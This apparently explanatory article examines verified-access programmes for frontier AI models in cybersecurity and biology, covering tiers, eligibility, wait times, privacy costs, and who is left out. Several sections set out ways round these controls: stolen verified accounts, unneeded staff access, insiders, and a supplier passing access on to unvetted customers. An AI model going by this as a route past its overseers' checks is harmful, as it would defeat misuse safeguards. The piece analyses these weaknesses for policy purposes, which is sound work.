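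Suppose one of 10,000 applicants is malicious, and a check admits 90% of honest applicants and 5% of malicious ones. About 9,000 honest people get in, and the malicious one has a 1 in 20 chance. The expected share of malicious people falls from 1 in 10,000 applicants to about 1 in 180,000 of those admitted.

But the check has turned away about 1,000 honest people, and its value depends on only 5% of malicious applicants passing. If they pass as often as honest applicants, the malicious share of approved users stays at 1 in 10,000. That could happen with applicants from a state laboratory, who have genuine degrees and addresses.

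A photo ID ties an account to a person the police could find, which may deter misuse. A certificate shows that a tester passed an exam, and a signed authorisation shows that a system's owner agreed to a test. None of these documents shows what the person will ask for next month. In 2010, the US Justice Department concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an Army biodefence laboratory, had sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. He died before any trial, so no court tested that conclusion. Someone with his job would have passed almost any credential check.

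### Anthropic's three cyber tiers

In October 2026, Anthropic replaced the single level of access in its Cyber Verification Program with three tiers. All three include Mythos as well as Opus and Sonnet models.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it covers | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming reported flaws | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development, building attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, research into the most severe techniques |
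| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| User limit | None by default | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

Every tier prohibits some activity, including mass destruction of data or devices, attacks that overload a service until it stops working, physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with a stated malicious purpose. Unlike the old programme's rules, the new list doesn't name mass data theft, and the Red Team tier covers "adversary emulation", which means copying the methods of real attackers. But Anthropic presents the list as examples, so approved testers can't assume that anything missing from it is allowed.

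Defense applicants must prove their identity, describe their security work and accept the programme's terms. Red Team applicants must supply much more. A company's own testing team needs proof of the company's security programme, such as a recent audit certificate or a paid bug bounty that has run for at least a year. The team must also name its leader, show evidence of skill, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Because that confirmation covers the team's general practice, it wouldn't stop one member from attacking a system whose owner never agreed.

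An established testing firm needs only one piece of evidence in its own name, such as an accreditation or credit for a recent entry in CVE, the public catalogue of known software flaws. A smaller firm without such evidence must be at least a year old, employ at least two certified testers, publish information about its services and supply a recent client reference or similar document. Anthropic wants evidence it can check independently, and says a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

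An organisation applying for Specialized Access has to show that it is authorised to test critical systems and list what it cannot do in the Red Team tier. Operating a power grid is not enough to qualify. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for this tier. Anthropic explained in October that members of Project Glasswing move into it without a new approval for current models. They may be a large share of its users, because Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* records that Glasswing expanded by about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries.

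Anthropic has published target response times, but actual waits may differ. In October it aimed to answer all applicants within seven business days, and it has since set the separate targets in the table. Under the old programme, the researcher at AppSec Santa waited less than three and a half hours. Red Team reviews now take longer than their two-week target, which Anthropic attributes to high demand. Applicants who qualify for a lower tier can use it while they wait, and rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

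OpenAI also runs a scheme for verified professionals, called Trusted Access for Cyber. Liu, who enrolled in it and applied to Anthropic's, writes in *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1* that the two are similar.

### Programmes for biologists

Users approved for cybersecurity work are still subject to the biology safeguards. Life scientists need separate approval through Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program. In August 2026, Anthropic promised a verification route for the dual-use fields in which Fable 5 still sent requests to a weaker model. It announced the program with Mythos 5.1 in September, and vetted scientists can now use it to access Mythos 5.2.

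How much verified professionals gain depends on their field. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of research tasks, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%, a gap Anthropic attributes to tasks that Fable's safeguards interrupted. Most scientists who do similar work would therefore gain little from verification. A virologist could gain far more, because so much of their work is in a restricted field.

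OpenAI offers biologists less restricted access to its services through a programme for "select institutions" that already have service agreements with it. According to OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, the company considers an institution's biosafety and security controls and its planned use of the model. Approved users get more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, but OpenAI still blocks answers associated with weaponization and monitors for abuse. The company acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for researchers doing beneficial work.

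Biosafety controls are good evidence that a laboratory can contain a virus but weaker evidence about the intentions of its staff, although regular inspections give a dishonest employee less privacy.

Google DeepMind's plans are at an earlier stage. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the company will look to provide trusted access to its frontier Gemini models and its specialised science models while working with the UK's new AI Biosecurity Lab. The government is putting £100 million into the lab, and OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million. Including specialised models makes sense because some of them can design biological sequences without a large chatbot, so checking chatbot users doesn't control who runs them. Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used two such models, Evo 1 and Evo 2, to design viruses that infected and killed bacteria.

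Drug companies have a commercial reason to hesitate before describing their projects to Anthropic. Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly set up a biology lab* reports that Anthropic has built a physical laboratory and announced in June that it intended to run its own drug programmes. The company says the laboratory is not specifically for drug discovery. Still, Anthropic may end up deciding how much help a competitor gets, which strengthens the general objection to letting private companies control access.

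### An independent bug hunter

For example, a bug hunter who works alone and lives on the rewards companies pay for reported flaws doesn't need approval to search open-source code for vulnerabilities. If Claude blocks her when she tries to confirm that a flaw is real, she can apply for Defense Access.

She first needs a paid account. She then shows a physical government ID, possibly with a live selfie, and describes her work. If her documents are in order, she could have a decision in two days. Anthropic's rules allow her to use the access for bug bounties and for reporting flaws to maintainers, as long as she works independently and not for a client.

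Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, less than a third of what Mythos Preview cost in April. On Pro, the cheapest paid plan, she has to buy usage credits to use it. A long search that finds nothing could still cost more than she can afford.

She may next want to turn a crash into a complete exploit, perhaps because the bounty pays more for one, but Anthropic puts exploit development in the Red Team tier, which is closed to individuals. She could register a company, and a recent CVE credit in its name might be enough proof of its work. Without that credit or an accreditation, the company would need two certified testers, so she could not qualify alone. The company would also need an Enterprise or API account and the tier's security controls, including background checks and limits on outgoing network traffic.

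Working for a client could also be an obstacle, because examining a company's code for hire counts as external use and needs a separate approval. Anthropic asks applicants for a security contact and a company officer to sign off, so it evidently designed the application for firms.

### A university virology group

A hypothetical university group developing a vaccine would face different obstacles. Its leader could first sign up for Anthropic's team plan for scientists, which requires proof that she is a principal investigator (the head of a research project) or holds an equivalent post. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* says she can then add her laboratory's researchers and apply for up to $50,000 in usage credits per project. But this check only confirms her position. When Anthropic announced the plan in August, Fable still blocked professional biology, so the group would have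 had more usage but not the answers it needed.

To get those answers, the group has to go through the Life Sciences Verification Program. The group's location could matter a great deal. In September, Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to vetted organisations in the United States, so a group at an American university could apply from the start, while scientists working on a Lassa fever vaccine in Nigeria were left out.

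Even if the group gets access, it may have to leave its most sensitive data out of its questions, which would make the answers less useful. Its members may have unpublished sequences from a partner who doesn't want an AI company to store them. Mythos requires 30 days of data retention by default, and the current exception in Anthropic's terms for Mythos 5.2 covers only certain cyber customers who already had an exemption.

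Getting access from OpenAI might be easier if the university already has a service agreement, because the group can ask the university's account representative for an application. Without an agreement, the group doesn't meet the programme's basic condition. Even if approved, the group might not get answers to some questions about how a virus becomes more dangerous, because OpenAI still blocks content it associates with weaponization.

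### Stolen accounts and dishonest staff

Verified access makes approved accounts worth stealing. A thief who takes one over also gets the owner's verified status, so the classifiers treat the thief's requests more leniently.

As a first defence, Anthropic requires every organisation in the cyber programme to use multi-factor authentication, which means giving a second proof of identity besides a password. The upper tiers must use a kind that resists phishing, such as a physical security key. The key checks the site's address before it responds, so a fake login page can't collect anything useful. Anthropic extends the requirement for phishing-resistant authentication to Defense Access on 15 December 2026.

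Programs that use the model often log in with an API key, a long code that works like a password. Until 15 December, Defense users can use keys that expire within seven days. This limits how long a stolen key is useful, but an attacker could still use the model to build an exploit within hours. After that date, Defense Access no longer allows these keys. Anthropic recommends that programs instead prove their identity and receive temporary credentials.

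The upper tiers' limits of 75 and 25 users reduce the number of accounts a thief could target. Defense Access has no default limit, and on a Team plan it applies to everyone in the organisation. A thief could therefore get access to Mythos through the account of someone in marketing who doesn't need it. Enterprise and API customers can avoid this by giving access only to security staff.

A dishonest employee at an approved organisation may already have access and so doesn't have to steal it. Defense Access doesn't require background checks, but the upper tiers do, and they let an organisation add only people from the team it named in its application. Organisations attest to many of these controls themselves. Anthropic's software can keep a workspace inactive until its settings meet the rules, but it can't determine from those settings whether a background check was thorough.

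Anthropic also monitors approved users, and the cyber programme requires human review of automated flags by default. This may catch an employee whose requests stray from the work described in the application. Monitoring works less well when the crime resembles the job, as when a penetration tester also attacks a company that isn't a client. It can help investigators afterwards, but nobody can take back an exploit the tester has already copied.

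In biology there is more time to catch an insider, because they still have to make the weapon. Hindustan Times reports that the research organisation RAND recommends several layers of protection, including screening ingredients and detecting misuse, because no single safeguard can stop everyone.

### Access that passes to customers

A verified company might let its customers use the model without vetting them. The platform that Anthropic caught supplying Claude to life scientists in unsupported countries did something similar.

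Cyber approval by default covers only an organisation's own code, products and systems. A firm that wants to serve customers needs separate approval for each service. In what Anthropic calls a managed service, the firm's staff operate the model and customers receive a finished report or repaired code. In a constrained product, customers can use a tool built on the model but can't direct the model or read its raw output. Anthropic now accepts applications for these products at the Defense level, with data retention switched on. It doesn't yet accept products that let customers write their own prompts. A firm that serves customers without approval can lose its access.

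These restrictions make misuse harder, but a useful security report has to describe the flaws in the code. A customer who submits someone else's code to a scanner could therefore learn how to attack that code, even if the scanner hides the model's exact words. The supplier has to check that the customer owns the code, much as Anthropic checked the supplier.

Several suppliers have announced that they joined the programme. Escape describes building offensive security tools as "the whole platform" and says it will use the access for research. The chief product officer of ArmorCode told SecurityBrief that verified access gives his company's customers an accurate picture of their risks. These companies are promoting their own products, so their statements are better evidence of who gets access than of how many attacks it has prevented.

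Anthropic also offers narrower products that require less trust in each customer. In August it put Mythos 5 into Claude Security and said partners' defensive tools would get the model later. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) also announced a $35 million fund to help secure open-source software. Maintainers who can't meet the conditions for the upper tiers may benefit from both the products and the fund.

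### Small and foreign applicants

The programme's conditions favour organisations that already have audits, certificates and a compliance department. A large bank can reuse documents it prepared for its auditors, while two excellent testers who started a firm six months ago might have to wait until it is a year old. Anthropic could reduce this disadvantage by accepting references from maintainers who have worked with an applicant, though it would have to check that the references were genuine.

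Certification cannot remove some of the risks of giving foreign organisations access. Anthropic considers the laws where an applicant operates and the chance that someone will divert the capability or force the organisation to hand over its access. It could therefore turn down a hospital's security team because of the hospital's government. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because those customers might repurpose the model.

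The US government's role in the top tier also creates a problem for foreign infrastructure operators. A European electricity company that wants this level of access to test its control systems has to accept a review involving the US government, and it may not want to reveal where it thinks its systems are weak. Anthropic says it is working with the US government to make more organisations eligible, in the US and abroad. But a later change in US policy could cut off an approved organisation, as the export controls of June 2026 cut off foreign users.

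### The price in privacy

Anthropic requires data retention in the cyber programme so that it can look for misuse. The stored prompts may include a client's source code or descriptions of unpatched flaws, which would be useful to an attacker who obtained them.

Organisations with an existing exemption for Fable or Mythos can use the programme internally without retention, but new applicants have to accept retention for now. Anthropic is testing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which runs the monitoring on customers' own systems. Eligible customers would no longer have to hand over stored conversations for routine checks, though their work would still be monitored.

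The programme also excludes some defenders because of the cloud service their company uses. Amazon Bedrock, which sells access to Claude, doesn't yet support the human review that the programme normally requires, so its customers can join only if they already have a retention exemption.

### Approved users who are still blocked

After approval, an administrator of an Enterprise or API account still has to assign the access to the right people or workspace, and a tester in the wrong workspace remains blocked. In the upper tiers, every administrator counts towards the limit on people. If an organisation exceeds its limit, all its workspaces lose access until it removes someone, so adding a 26th person to a Specialized team could interrupt the work of the other 25.

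A request may also require a higher tier than the user has. Someone with Defense Access who is responding to a break-in can study the attacker's malware, but may lose Claude's help when they try to recreate the attack. A two-week review of a Red Team application would come too late for an urgent case.

The classifiers still make mistakes, and Anthropic warns that approved users may run into refusals and blocks during work that their tier allows. Cyber approval also leaves the safeguards for other subjects on, so a team approved to test the security of a DNA synthesis machine's software could still trigger the biology classifier.
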